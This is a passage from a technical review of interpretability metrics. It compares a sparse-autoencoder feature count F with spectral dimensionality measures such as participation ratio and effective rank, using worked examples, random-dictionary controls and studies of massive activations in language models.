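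The same problem affects $\psi$. If feature A of the pentagon had 96% of the activation and the other four had 1% each, $F$ would be 1.25 and $\psi$ would be 0.63. By the paper's interpretation, the layer would be below the point where superposition begins, even though the five directions would still overlap exactly as before.

If "interference-free" instead means that some readout recovers every feature without error, $F$ can overestimate the number of neurons needed. The pentagon has an $F$ of 5 but needs only two neurons, because the ReLU readout removes the overlap when one feature is active at a time. Part of the claim still holds, because when $F$ exceeds the width, more latents are active than there are dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular.

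The width a layer needs for accurate recovery depends heavily on how many features are active at once, which $F$ does not measure. Shi and colleagues review results for readouts that search for the sparsest explanation of an activation vector. If $k$ of $d$ features are active, a width proportional to $k \ln(d/k)$ is enough under suitable conditions. For 1,000 equally used features, this width is about 33 times larger with 100 active at once than with one, but $F$ is 1,000 in both cases. A single linear readout needs a width that grows nearly as the square of $k$.

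Bereska and colleagues also justify the entropy by listing properties they consider necessary for a count, such as continuity and additivity for independent sets of features. But Rényi entropies of other positive orders share most of these properties. Order 1, the Shannon entropy, differs from the others in its link to average message length, and that link does not lead to a number of neurons.

The best evidence for reading $F$ as an absolute number comes from an experiment by Bereska and colleagues. They used Tracr, a tool that translates short programs into transformer weights, to build two models that run simple algorithms, one that reverses a sequence and another that sorts it. They then compressed the activations into fewer and fewer dimensions. The reversal model began with 45 dimensions and an $F$ of about 12. It worked until the number of dimensions was close to $F$, and further compression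 reduced $F$ and then destroyed the model's performance. The sorting model, with an $F$ of about 10, behaved the same way, as did models trained from scratch.

In those models, $F$ was close to the number of dimensions the task required. Bereska and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithms use their features on most inputs, which leaves no room for overlap. Language models have many features that are rarely active, so the two numbers can differ widely.

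When discussing limitations, Bereska and colleagues more cautiously describe $F$ as the effective size of the alphabet that a layer uses for internal communication, and they recommend it for comparing networks measured in the same way. This interpretation is more defensible because the formula computes an effective number of symbols. They also warn that autoencoders trained differently can give different counts for the same network, that latents with no role in the network can inflate the count, and that poor reconstruction can lower it.

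### Random dictionaries

Even a comparison is informative only if $F$ depends on something the network has learned. Suppose two neurons produce activation vectors of length 1 that point in every direction equally often, forming a complete circle with no separate features. A dictionary of 100 evenly spaced directions, with only the nearest one active on each input, explains more than 99.9% of the variance and gives an $F$ of 100. With 200 directions, $F$ would be 200 for the same network.

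Korznikov and colleagues ran controls of this kind on real models. They trained ordinary autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with three restricted versions. The first had fixed random latent directions. The second let each direction move only while its cosine with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. The third had fixed random encoder weights, which largely determine when each latent activates.

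The table gives results for one type of autoencoder on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and about 160 active at a time. Probing measures how well the single best latent identifies a concept, such as the language of a text; guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

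| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe each of 200 latents and then use the description to predict where the latent would activate. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained autoencoder and 88% for the one whose directions stayed near their starting points.

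They conclude that high scores on these tests do not show that an autoencoder has found a model's features. The scores are close, but the fully trained autoencoders did significantly better in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

The version that keeps its directions near a random start is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that starting point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The latents could therefore have moved a long way towards real features, even though Korznikov and colleagues calculate a chance below $10^{-300}$ that any given feature lies within the permitted range of a starting direction. The version with fixed directions is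 a cleaner control, and it did much worse on reconstruction and causal editing.

A count of active latents seems uninformative here, because it barely differs between the trained autoencoders and the controls. About 0.1% of latents were dead in the trained autoencoders, 0.5% in those with fixed directions and 1% in those with a fixed encoder, which leaves between 73,000 and 73,700 active latents in a dictionary of 73,728. $F$ might separate the versions better, because it depends on how the activation is distributed. Korznikov and colleagues did not compute it, though they could have done so from the activations they already had.

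### Untrained networks

While a random dictionary tests the autoencoder, training an ordinary autoencoder on a network with random weights tests whether a count depends on what the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some of their networks had the weights they start training with, and others had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As a control, they also gave a trained model random noise in place of each token.

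In many settings, the autoencoders for random and trained networks had similar reconstruction scores, and the descriptions of their latents were similarly accurate. The noise control did much worse. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for small models such as Pythia-70M, the model for which Bereska and colleagues report $F$.

Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens. In the trained networks, this entropy rose from layer to layer as latents came to respond to a wider variety of tokens. In the random networks, it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way, with many latents responding to only one or a few tokens.

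This entropy describes how one latent's activation is spread over tokens, whereas $F$ describes how the total activation is spread over latents. A network can have low entropy over tokens and a high $F$. In an extreme case, each latent would respond to a single token, always with the same strength. $F$ would then be the exponentiated entropy of the token frequencies, which depends only on the text. A random network could therefore have a large $F$, possibly larger than a trained one's.

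Heap and colleagues consider two explanations for the structure in random networks. The text may contain many sparse features that random weights preserve, or random layers may make their inputs sparser. In small experiments, they found some support for both. For instance, passing a set of word vectors through a random two-layer network made them easier to reconstruct from a few latents. Either effect would contribute to $F$ without any learning.

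Neither Heap and colleagues nor Bereska and colleagues report $F$ for an untrained language model, so the size of this contribution is unknown. Pythia-70M would be a natural model for measuring it, since both teams have studied that model. Comparing the trained model with a randomised one would need new autoencoders for both, with the same dictionary size, sparsity and text, because the existing dictionaries fit only the trained model's activations.

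## Why the counts disagree on the same activations

$F$ depends on a dictionary and the participation ratio depends on a covariance matrix, so the two need not agree. The spectral counts are all computed from the same eigenvalues, but they can still differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

### Two worked spectra

Take a layer of width 512 whose covariance has 511 eigenvalues equal to 1 and one equal to 511. The total variance is 1,022. The strong direction has half of it, and each of the others has a share of 1/1,022. The participation ratio is

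$$\text{PR} = \frac{1}{0.5^2 + 511/1022^2} = \frac{1}{0.2505} = 3.99 .$$

The entropy of the same shares gives the eigenvalue form of effective rank:

$$\text{erank}(C) = \exp\left(\tfrac12 \ln 2 + \tfrac12 \ln 1022\right) = \sqrt{2044} = 45.2 .$$

For the singular-value form we take square roots first. The strong direction then has size 22.6 against 1 for each of the others. The sizes add up to 533.6, and the strong direction's share falls from 50% to 4.2%:

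$$\text{erank}(X) = \exp\left(0.042 \ln 23.6 + 0.958 \ln 533.6\right) = 468 .$$

The participation ratio is low because it squares each direction's share of the variance, which nearly eliminates the weak directions. Together they hold half of the variance but contribute only 0.2% of the sum of squares. If that half lay in 50 equal directions instead of 511, the participation ratio would barely change, from 3.99 to 3.92. The eigenvalue form of effective rank would fall from 45 to 14, and the singular-value form from 468 to 45. In a layer of width 4,096 with the same split, the participation ratio is still 4, while the eigenvalue form is 128 and the singular-value form is 3,901.

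A large gap does not require an outlier. Suppose that 1,000 eigenvalues fall smoothly as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. They add up to 7.485 and their squares to 1.644, so the participation ratio is $7.485^2/1.644$, or 34. For the entropies it helps to work with the original numbers. If a list of numbers $a_i$ adds up to $T$, the entropy of its shares is

$$H = \ln T - \frac{1}{T}\sum_i a_i \ln a_i .$$

With $a_i = 1/i$, the sum on the right is −23.79, so $H = 2.013 + 3.178 = 5.191$ and the eigenvalue form is 180. With $a_i = 1/\sqrt{i}$, the total is 61.8 and the sum is −157.2, so $H = 4.124 + 2.544 = 6.668$ and the singular-value form is 787.

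| Count | One outlier, width 512 | Eigenvalues 1/i, width 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| Participation ratio | 4.0 | 34 |
| Effective rank, eigenvalue form | 45 | 180 |
| Order-2 number of the singular values | 279 | 510 |
| Effective rank, singular-value form | 468 | 787 |
| Rank | 512 | 1,000 |

The order-2 number of the singular values separates the effect of the order from the effect of taking square roots. On both spectra, taking square roots raises the count more than lowering the order from 2 to 1 does.

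Such gaps also occur in trained networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) measured TabPFNv2, which makes predictions from tables of data, on 49 datasets with five random seeds each. In block 1, the effective rank averaged 42.0 and the participation ratio averaged 1.87. A third measure, which estimates dimension from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours, gave 8.8. The effective rank is almost certainly the singular-value form, because with a participation ratio of 1.87, the eigenvalue form could reach 42 only in a layer more than 100,000 neurons wide.

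The two spectral counts also order the blocks differently. From block 0 to block 1, the effective rank rises from 40.4 to 42.0, its highest value, while the participation ratio falls from 2.53 to 1.87. The participation ratio is highest in the last block, at 3.25, where the effective rank is only 25.2.

### Outlier dimensions in language models

In many language models, a few neurons in the residual stream have enormous values, often thousands of times the median and mostly on the first token of a text. These values, called massive activations, can give one direction nearly all the variance.

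*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) counts how many principal directions are needed to explain 50%, 70% and 90% of the variance in residual-stream activations for English nouns, verbs and adjectives in running text. The table gives the results for the middle layer of six models.

| Model | Width | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
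| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 8 | 130 | 794 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 240 | 727 | 2,051 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 310 | 896 | 2,279 |

The counts are low in only part of a model. Qwen2.5-1.5B needs 835 directions to explain 90% of the variance in its first layer and 452 in its last. The drop in the middle layers coincides with outliers. The largest activations in those layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B are around 8,000, while those in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B reach only 30 to 40, and only in the final layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) also concludes that massive activations are the main cause of low spectral entropy in middle layers.

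Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the share of variance in the leading direction at the middle layer, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text. It was 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, 97.0% in GPT-2, 95.7% in Pythia-6.9B and 70.0% in Gemma-2-9B. If the leading direction has a share $w$, the participation ratio is at most $1/w^2$, regardless of the rest of the spectrum. The participation ratio is therefore at most 2.04 in Gemma-2-9B and 1.06 in GPT-2. GPT-2's effective rank is at most 1.4 when computed from eigenvalues, but could be as high as 390 out of 768 when computed from singular values.

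Their figure for Llama-3.1-8B is 96.9%, whereas Li and Subramani needed 240 directions for half of the variance. The choice of tokens probably explains the difference. Llama's outliers are concentrated on a special token that marks the start of the text, and Li and Subramani left it out because they measured only words. When Delisle and Tan left out the first position, the leading direction's share in Llama fell from 97% to 3%. This raises the participation ratio from at most 1.07 to at least 33, provided no other direction then has a larger share. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%, so dropping one token per text does not work for every model.

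The leading direction's share of the variance also depends on depth. In Pythia-1.4B it is 93 to 94% at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the final layer, so the participation ratio must rise from below 1.2 to at least 9. A plot of the ratio across layers would show a large increase at the end of the network, even if the only change were that the outliers shrank.

### What removing the outliers assumes

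Projecting the strong direction out of the 512-dimensional example leaves 511 equal eigenvalues, so every spectral count becomes 511. This assumes that the direction isn't part of the content being counted. Removing it lowers the number of dimensions by only one, whereas keeping it lowers the participation ratio from 511 to 4. Reporting the removed direction's share of the eigenvalue sum alongside the count shows both how strong that direction was and how many dimensions the rest occupies.

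However, the outliers are not noise, since setting even the largest few to zero makes a model collapse, according to an earlier finding cited in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026). Vemula also tested whether outliers arise because the model uses the residual stream both as working space and to read out its answer. Small language models with a separate, protected channel for the answer developed an outlier in that channel anyway.

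The size of an outlier seems to matter less than its presence. In the larger of Vemula's two sets of models (290 million parameters), a standard model's most extreme neuron was 28.3 times as active as the median neuron. Normalising some of the vectors inside the attention blocks reduced this to 6.8 times, with nearly the same prediction quality. Vemula did not compute a participation ratio, but that measure would be sensitive to such a change because variance grows with the square of activation.

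The effect of standardising, which divides each neuron's activation by its standard deviation, depends on how the outlier direction is spread across the neurons. If the outlier direction in the example is a single neuron, standardising makes all 512 variances equal and every count becomes 512. If it is spread evenly over four neurons, the participation ratio becomes 500. If it is spread evenly over all 512, every neuron already has the same variance, so the counts stay at 4, 45 and 468. In language models a few neurons carry the outliers, so standardising usually has a large effect. It also gives every neuron equal weight, including neurons that carry little besides noise.

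Whitening goes further and rescales the principal directions to equal variance. Every spectral count then equals the rank, so whitening removes the information these counts measure. It can still help train a sparse autoencoder. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan found that a regularised version reduced the reconstruction error outside the leading direction by 39%, but multiplied the total error by 2.4.

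Whether to discount weak directions depends on what they contain. In *Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality*, Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) estimated how many variables two sets of measurements share. They trained a pair of networks to compress both sets and computed a participation ratio from the covariance between the outputs. They chose order 2 because it suppresses the tail of weak, noisy directions. On artificial data, it recovered the true number of variables when the signal was strong enough and the sample large enough.

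Low-variance directions can be essential to a language model. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) studied 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The direction that determines the score of the predicted token was nearly perpendicular to the directions of greatest variance. Interventions on the large low-variance remainder of the residual stream also showed that generation depends on it. A model can therefore have a low participation ratio and still need thousands of directions.

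Preprocessing can also change the dictionary without changing the spectrum. Subtracting the average activation vector, for example, does not change the covariance. But *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) shows that a large average can leave most latents dead if it isn't subtracted. If a neuron has a large, nearly constant value, latents whose starting directions point away from it receive a negative input on every example and never activate. Among latents that do activate, those most aligned with the average can crowd out the rest.

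In AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure, 98% of latents were dead before training began. Subtracting the average reduced that share to under 5%. If 70% of a dictionary of 32,000 latents remained dead after training, $F$ could not exceed 9,600.

### Splitting latents

Suppose every latent in a dictionary splits into two latents that share its direction and take turns activating. By the doubling property, $F$ doubles, so for the pentagon it would go from 5 to 10. The network's activations do not change, so the participation ratio and both forms of effective rank stay the same.

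Real dictionaries split less evenly. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared activation rates in sparse autoencoders of different sizes and found that larger ones keep a similar number of coarse latents and add a longer tail of more specific ones, so $F$ grows more slowly. If 100 equally active latents split uniformly into 1,000, $F$ rises from 100 to 1,000. If the 100 instead keep 90% of the activation and 900 new latents share the other 10% equally, $F$ rises only to 172.

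Training can also produce near-duplicate latents. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) looked for redundant pairs among the top 100 latents of each of more than 600 sparse autoencoders. In ordinary ReLU autoencoders, 71% of these latents belonged to at least one redundant pair, compared with 21% in TopK autoencoders and 4% in Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size. Bereska and colleagues trained ordinary ReLU autoencoders, so duplicates could have inflated their counts without changing the spectral counts of the same layers.

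### Latents that fire together

Now suppose five latents with perpendicular directions always fire together with equal strength $s$, which varies from input to input. Each has a fifth of the activation, so $F$ is 5. The activation vector is $s\,(w_1 + w_2 + w_3 + w_4 + w_5)$, which always lies on one line, so every spectral count is 1. A single latent pointing along that line would reconstruct the activations equally well and give an $F$ of 1.

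The dictionary an autoencoder learns depends on how training enforces sparsity. Suppose five features with perpendicular unit directions are all active at strength $s$. Their sum has length $\sqrt{5}s$, so a single latent along that sum needs an activation of about $2.24s$, while five separate latents need a total of $5s$. A penalty on total activation therefore favours the single latent. TopK training favours neither if it allows at least five active latents.

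Delisle and Tan make the same argument about the outlier direction, and results from their TopK autoencoders support it. In each of ten models, between 38 and 106 latents partly aligned with the leading direction and jointly reconstructed it. Hardly any of these latents reappeared when training started from a different random seed. The median in GPT-2 was 65. It fell to one when they initialized one latent along the leading direction, though the reconstruction of everything else became slightly worse.

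The direction that pulls the participation ratio towards 1 can therefore add dozens of latents to a dictionary count. The effect on $F$ depends on the direction's share $p$ of the activation. Dividing that share equally among 65 latents multiplies $F$ by $65^p$, which is 1.5 when $p$ is 10% and 8 when $p$ is 50%.

Adding a penalty on total activation did not make the decomposition smaller in practice. In GPT-2, the number of partly aligned latents rose from 65 to 1,307, but 72% of them reappeared in another run, compared with 3% without the penalty. A count can therefore be reproducible and still depend heavily on the training method.

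Bereska and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that latents which always occur together are probably pieces of one feature. They tried to find these groups using the eigenvalues of a co-occurrence matrix but gave up, arguing that a covariance matrix cannot have a rank above the layer's width. That limit applies to the layer's activations and the autoencoder's reconstructions of them, but not to the latent activations, because the ReLU that produces them is not linear. In the pentagon example, the matrix of average products between latents has 1/5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its rank is 5 although the layer has two neurons.

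*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) computes the effective rank of this kind of matrix. The result is 1 for the five latents that fire together and 5 for the pentagon, so the effective rank corrects for latents firing together while still counting features in superposition. It does not correct for splitting, because two latents that take turns never fire together. Replacing every latent with such a pair therefore doubles this count as well.

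### One dominant latent

A dictionary with 100 equally active latents has an $F$ of 100. Adding one latent that takes 90% of the total activation reduces $F$ to 2.2, even though the other 100 are as active as before. In general, if a new latent takes a share $p$ of the new total and the others keep their proportions,

$$F_{\text{new}} = e^{h(p)}\, F_{\text{old}}^{\,1-p}, \qquad h(p) = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

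For $p = 0.9$ this is $1.38 \times 100^{0.1}$, or 2.19.

Adding a feature increases the count if all features remain equally active, but it can lower the count otherwise, so the statement by Bereska and colleagues in an appendix that adding features with positive probability always increases the count is not true in general. With 100 equal latents, a new one raises $F$ only if its share of total activation is below about 2.7%, or equivalently, if its total activation is less than about 2.8 times that of each existing latent. Above that share, the loss of evenness outweighs the extra entry.

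The spectral response depends on why the latent has so much activation. Suppose that all 101 directions are perpendicular and consider three cases.

- The new latent fires on every input with constant strength. It shifts the average activation vector and adds no variance. If the other latents vary independently and equally, all the spectral counts remain at 100.
- The new latent is common but no stronger than the others. It fires on 90% of inputs, each of the other latents fires on 0.1%, and exactly one is active at a time. The participation ratio is 4.3, the eigenvalue effective rank is 22 and the singular-value form is 89.
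- The new latent is 900 times as strong as each of the others, and its activation varies in proportion. Its variance is then 810,000 times theirs. The participation ratio and the eigenvalue form both fall to 1.00, and the singular-value form falls to 2.19, exactly the same as $F$.

The last match occurs because the singular-value form and $F$ apply the same entropy formula to the same numbers. The singular values have the same shares as the latents' total activations when features are perpendicular and uncorrelated, and the ratio of standard deviation to average activation is the same for every feature. Superposition, constant latents and differences in how often features occur each break this equality.

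### Comparisons on one model

No published study appears to report $F$ together with a participation ratio or an effective rank for the same activations. Bereska and colleagues note that $F$ rises and falls across the layers of Pythia-70M in a pattern resembling that in a 2019 study of intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe a cloud of points locally. That study predates Pythia, so it measured different networks.

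Wang and colleagues come closest, because they link dead latents to the low effective rank of attention outputs. But the number of latents that ever activate is an order-0 count, so it gives no direct information about $F$. It can also change when the effective rank does not. Simon and colleagues show that a large average activation vector can leave latents dead. That vector does not affect the effective rank, because Wang and colleagues subtract it before computing the rank.

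*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge* (2026) compares sparse autoencoder latents with principal directions in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. Across 18 layers, only 189 of 82,525 latents had a cosine above 0.7 with any of the 50 leading principal directions of their layer. The paper treats this as confirmation of massive superposition, but latents can fail to align with principal directions without any superposition. If several perpendicular features have nearly equal variance, small correlations between them can make the principal directions mixtures of all of them. The 50 directions also explained only 31 to 38% of the variance in each layer, whereas the autoencoders explained 77 to 85%.

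Schaeffer and colleagues made a more direct comparison, though not on network layers. They collected metaphors about 12 topics from language models, labelled the idea in each one and converted the texts into vectors. "Time" was the second least diverse topic by the order-1 effective number of ideas, but one of the two most diverse by the effective rank and participation ratio of the vectors. Most of the answers compared time to a river, and the small differences among them pointed in many directions. Effective rank and participation ratio both ignore how large the variation is, so a tight cluster can score higher than a widely scattered one.

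Pythia-70M would also suit a direct comparison of $F$ with the spectral counts because its autoencoders are public. A fair test would use the same tokens for every count and report results with and without the leading direction, along with the largest mass share.

### How each count responds to a change

The table lists the worked examples, with an arrow between the values before and after each change and a single number where the value stays the same. In the last two rows, the effect on $F$ depends on how the autoencoder is trained.

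| Change | Participation ratio | Effective rank, eigenvalue form | Effective rank, singular-value form | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon: split every latent into two that take turns | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 → 10 |
| Replace one latent with five that always fire together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 → 5 |
| Add a constant latent with 90% of activation to 100 equal ones | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 → 2.2 |
| Add a frequent latent with 90% of activation, one active at a time | 99 → 4.3 | 99 → 22 | 99 → 89 | 100 → 2.2 |
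| Add a strong, varying latent with 90% of activation | 100 → 1.0 | 100 → 1.0 | 100 → 2.2 | 100 → 2.2 |
| Give one of 512 equal directions 511 times the variance | 512 → 4 | 512 → 45 | 512 → 468 | Varies |
| Add a large constant offset to the 512 equal directions | 512 | 512 | 512 | Can fall if latents die |

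## Whether a count can exceed the width

In the pentagon example, every spectral count is 2 and $F$ is 5. Because the layer has two neurons, no pattern of activity could raise a spectral count above 2. $F$ is not limited by the width, so it can reflect superposition, but it can also exceed the width when the layer stores no features.

### The ceiling on spectral counts

The activation covariance of a layer with $N$ neurons has $N$ eigenvalues, so its rank is at most $N$. The rank is the largest of the spectral counts, as shown earlier, so the participation ratio and both forms of effective rank are also at most $N$.

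The same limit applies without centring and after rescaling the neurons, because the matrix still has $N$ rows and columns. A small sample lowers the limit, since $P$ centred activation vectors span at most $P-1$ dimensions.

A participation ratio can still exceed the number of recorded neurons, because the correction for small samples estimates the ratio for a whole population, including neurons that the experiment missed. If 100 recorded neurons and 1,000 inputs give an uncorrected ratio of 50, the corrected ratio is $1/(0.02 - 0.001 - 0.01)$, or about 111. The limit is the size of the population, and the excess over 100 does not come from superposition. In an artificial network, where researchers read every neuron, only sampling error can push a corrected estimate above the width.

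### What the covariance leaves out

The pentagon shows that no formula based on the covariance matrix can get around the ceiling, even if it uses the principal directions as well as the eigenvalues. The pentagon's covariance matrix has 0.5 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere. A layer whose two neurons vary independently, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.5, has the same covariance matrix.

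The second layer's cloud looks the same from every angle, so it has no five-fold structure, and it could be described as two perpendicular features of continuously varying strength. Any formula that uses only the covariance must return the same answer for both layers. An answer of 5 is wrong for the normal cloud, and an answer of 2 misses three of the pentagon's features. The same argument applies to a layer of any width, because a normal cloud can have any covariance matrix.

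The two clouds differ in other ways. All five pentagon points lie at distance 1 from the origin, while about 14% of the points in the normal cloud lie beyond distance 1.41. This difference shows up in the average fourth power of the activity along any direction in the pentagon's plane, which is 1.5 times the squared variance for the pentagon and 3 times for the normal cloud.

But a measure based on fourth powers would still fail to find the five features. In the earlier example of a layer with no distinct features, the activation vectors form a complete ring of radius 1. The ring and the pentagon have the same covariance and the same average for any product of up to four coordinates. They first differ in the fifth powers. If $\theta$ is the angle of the activation vector, $\cos 5\theta$ is a fifth-degree polynomial in the two coordinates, and its average is 1 for the pentagon and 0 for the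 ring. A hundred evenly spaced points on the ring would match the complete ring up to the 99th order.

### Every count on the pentagon

Some of the counts use the feature directions, which are known here. *Emergent phases of superposition* defines the participation ratio of feature norms by applying the order-2 formula to the squared lengths of these directions. The pentagon's five directions all have length 1, so the ratio is $5^2/5 = 5$.

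A feature's capacity measures how much of a dimension it has to itself:

$$\text{cap}_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}.$$

The sum includes the feature's overlap with itself. A direction perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, and overlap lowers it. For feature A the denominator is $1 + 2(0.31)^2 + 2(0.81)^2$, which is 2.5 before rounding, so its capacity is 0.4. The five capacities add up to 2.

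| Count | Computed from | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Covariance eigenvalues | 2 |
| Participation ratio | Covariance eigenvalues | 2 |
| Effective rank, eigenvalue form | Covariance eigenvalues | 2 |
| Effective rank, singular-value form | Singular values of the activations | 2 |
| Participation ratio over neurons | Neuron variances | 2 |
| Summed feature capacity | Feature directions | 2 |
| Participation ratio of feature norms | Feature directions | 5 |
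| $F$, if the autoencoder recovers the features | Mass shares of the latents | 5 |

The summed capacity uses the directions and still gives 2, so knowing them is not enough to get 5. The count depends on how the formula treats the overlaps. Dividing $5^2$ by the sum of all the squared inner products, which is 12.5, gives 2, while counting only each direction's overlap with itself gives $5^2/5$, or 5.

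### Why the capacities add up to at most the width

Shi and colleagues credit this limit to work by Adam Scherlis and others from 2022. It has a short proof. Let $S = \sum_j w_j w_j^\top$, and suppose that the directions span the whole layer, so that $S$ has an inverse. The denominator of the capacity is $w_i^\top S\, w_i$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\lVert w_i \rVert^4 \le (w_i^\top S\, w_i)(w_i^\top S^{-1} w_i),$$

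so $\text{cap}_i$ is at most $h_i = w_i^\top S^{-1} w_i$. The $h_i$, known in statistics as leverages, add up to the trace of $S^{-1}S$, which is $N$.

Summed capacity therefore shows how features divide the available dimensions, but the number of features has to be found another way. Elhage and colleagues, who called the same quantity feature dimensionality, found that capacities in their trained toy models clustered at simple fractions. Two opposite directions have a capacity of 1/2 each, three in a triangle have 2/3 each and four in a tetrahedron have 3/4 each, so the groups fill one, two and three dimensions respectively. The sum can also fall below the width when there are few features. Two directions at 45 degrees in a plane have capacities of 2/3 each, which add up to about 1.33 rather than 2.

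### The Welch bound as a price

The ceiling on the participation ratio also determines how much $M$ feature directions of length 1 must overlap in $N$ dimensions. The table of their inner products, $W^\top W$, has a trace of $M$ and at most $N$ nonzero eigenvalues. Its participation ratio is $M^2$ divided by the sum of all the squared inner products, and it cannot exceed $N$. The sum is therefore at least $M^2/N$. Subtracting the $M$ self-overlaps gives

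$$\sum_{i \ne j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \ge \frac{M(M-N)}{N}.$$

This is a form of the Welch bound, and for the pentagon it gives the 7.5 found earlier. The squared overlap, averaged over all pairs, is at least $(M-N)/(N(M-1))$. For the Pythia-70M autoencoders, which have 32,768 directions in 512 dimensions, this bound corresponds to a typical overlap of only 0.044. A limit of $N$ on the spectral counts is therefore compatible with many more features than neurons, provided the feature directions overlap at least this much.

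Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) show in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* that random directions can have close to the minimum interference, so an arrangement near that minimum is not evidence of a well-trained network. They find the best linear readout for each direction in a set, then divide the average squared interference by the smallest value possible for that number of directions and dimensions. The ratio is 1 exactly when all the leverages are equal. In seven sets of random directions, it was between 1.0000 and 1.0005.

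Borobia and colleagues examined 40 published weight matrices, 24 from sparse autoencoders and the rest from the MLP blocks of a language model. All 40 did worse than random directions of the same shape, with ratios of 1.006 to 1.202. They also compared autoencoders trained on a language model with ones trained the same way on a randomly initialised copy. In all ten pairs of layers, the autoencoder for the random copy had a ratio close to the minimum, between 1.004 and 1.007. The uneven leverage therefore reflects something the model learned, not a by-product of fitting an autoencoder. It is a better sign of learned structure than a high ratio of latents to neurons, because the researcher chooses that ratio, but it does not give the number of features.

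### Does the covariance of the latents have the same limit?

Bereska and colleagues give the width limit as a reason for using mass shares instead of the eigenvalues of the latents' covariance, but the limit does not hold for latents that a ReLU produces. The pentagon example shows how the count depends on the encoder.

The limit holds for a linear encoder. If $z = W_{\text{enc}}x + b$, the covariance of $z$ is $W_{\text{enc}}\, C\, W_{\text{enc}}^\top$, and multiplying $C$ by other matrices cannot raise its rank. For the pentagon, projecting each activation vector onto the five feature directions produces five numbers whose covariance has eigenvalues 1.25, 1.25, 0, 0 and 0, so the participation ratio is still 2.

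With a ReLU and a bias of −0.309 (minus the cosine of 72 degrees), each input activates exactly one latent, with strength 0.691. The uncentred matrix of average products then has five equal eigenvalues, so its rank and participation ratio are both 5.

Centring reduces both numbers to 4. The five latent activations always add up to 0.691, so they don't vary in the direction where all five rise together, and their covariance has four equal eigenvalues and one that is zero. Even without a bias, the ReLU is enough to raise a count above the width.

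| Encoder for the pentagon | Rank, centred | Participation ratio, centred | Participation ratio, uncentred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ReLU without a bias | 4 | 2.68 | 3.22 |
| ReLU with a bias of −0.309 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The limit for latent activations is therefore the dictionary size, as it is for $F$.

### Ten thousand features in a toy model

The toy model allows a larger test because its feature directions are known. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Lihao Guo, Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore trained models with 10,000 equally important features. Each feature was active on 0.5% of inputs, so an input had 50 active features on average. Their strengths were drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. The participation ratio of feature norms exceeded the number of neurons at every width they tested.

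In narrow models, the 10,000 features split into two groups, although they all had the same statistics. One group had directions of appreciable length, and the other had lengths close to zero. The participation ratio suits this case because it is very close to the size of the first group. That group was larger in wider models, and at a critical width all the features had directions of similar length. The number of stored features per neuron was highest near this width.

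The critical width grows roughly in proportion to $k \ln(M/k)$, where $k$ is the average number of active features. Guo, Liu and Gore explain this by comparing the loss from omitting a feature with the loss from storing it. Omitting a feature adds about the same loss at any width, while storing it adds interference, which grows with the number of active features and shrinks as the width increases. Storing every feature becomes worthwhile once the loss from interference falls to about the loss from omission. When some features are much more frequent than others, the model stores the frequent ones first and needs a greater width to store them all.

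A ratio above the width means that some of the directions overlap, but it doesn't show that the stored features can be recovered. Consider an untrained model of width 100, with an unfitted readout and 10,000 directions whose entries are independent and normally distributed. The squared lengths of these directions have a coefficient of variation of $\sqrt{2/100}$, so the participation ratio of the norms is $10{,}000/1.02$, or about 9,800. In the trained models, the evidence that the stored features are usable comes from the reconstruction error. Above the critical width, this error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the width.

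### When $F$ exceeds the width

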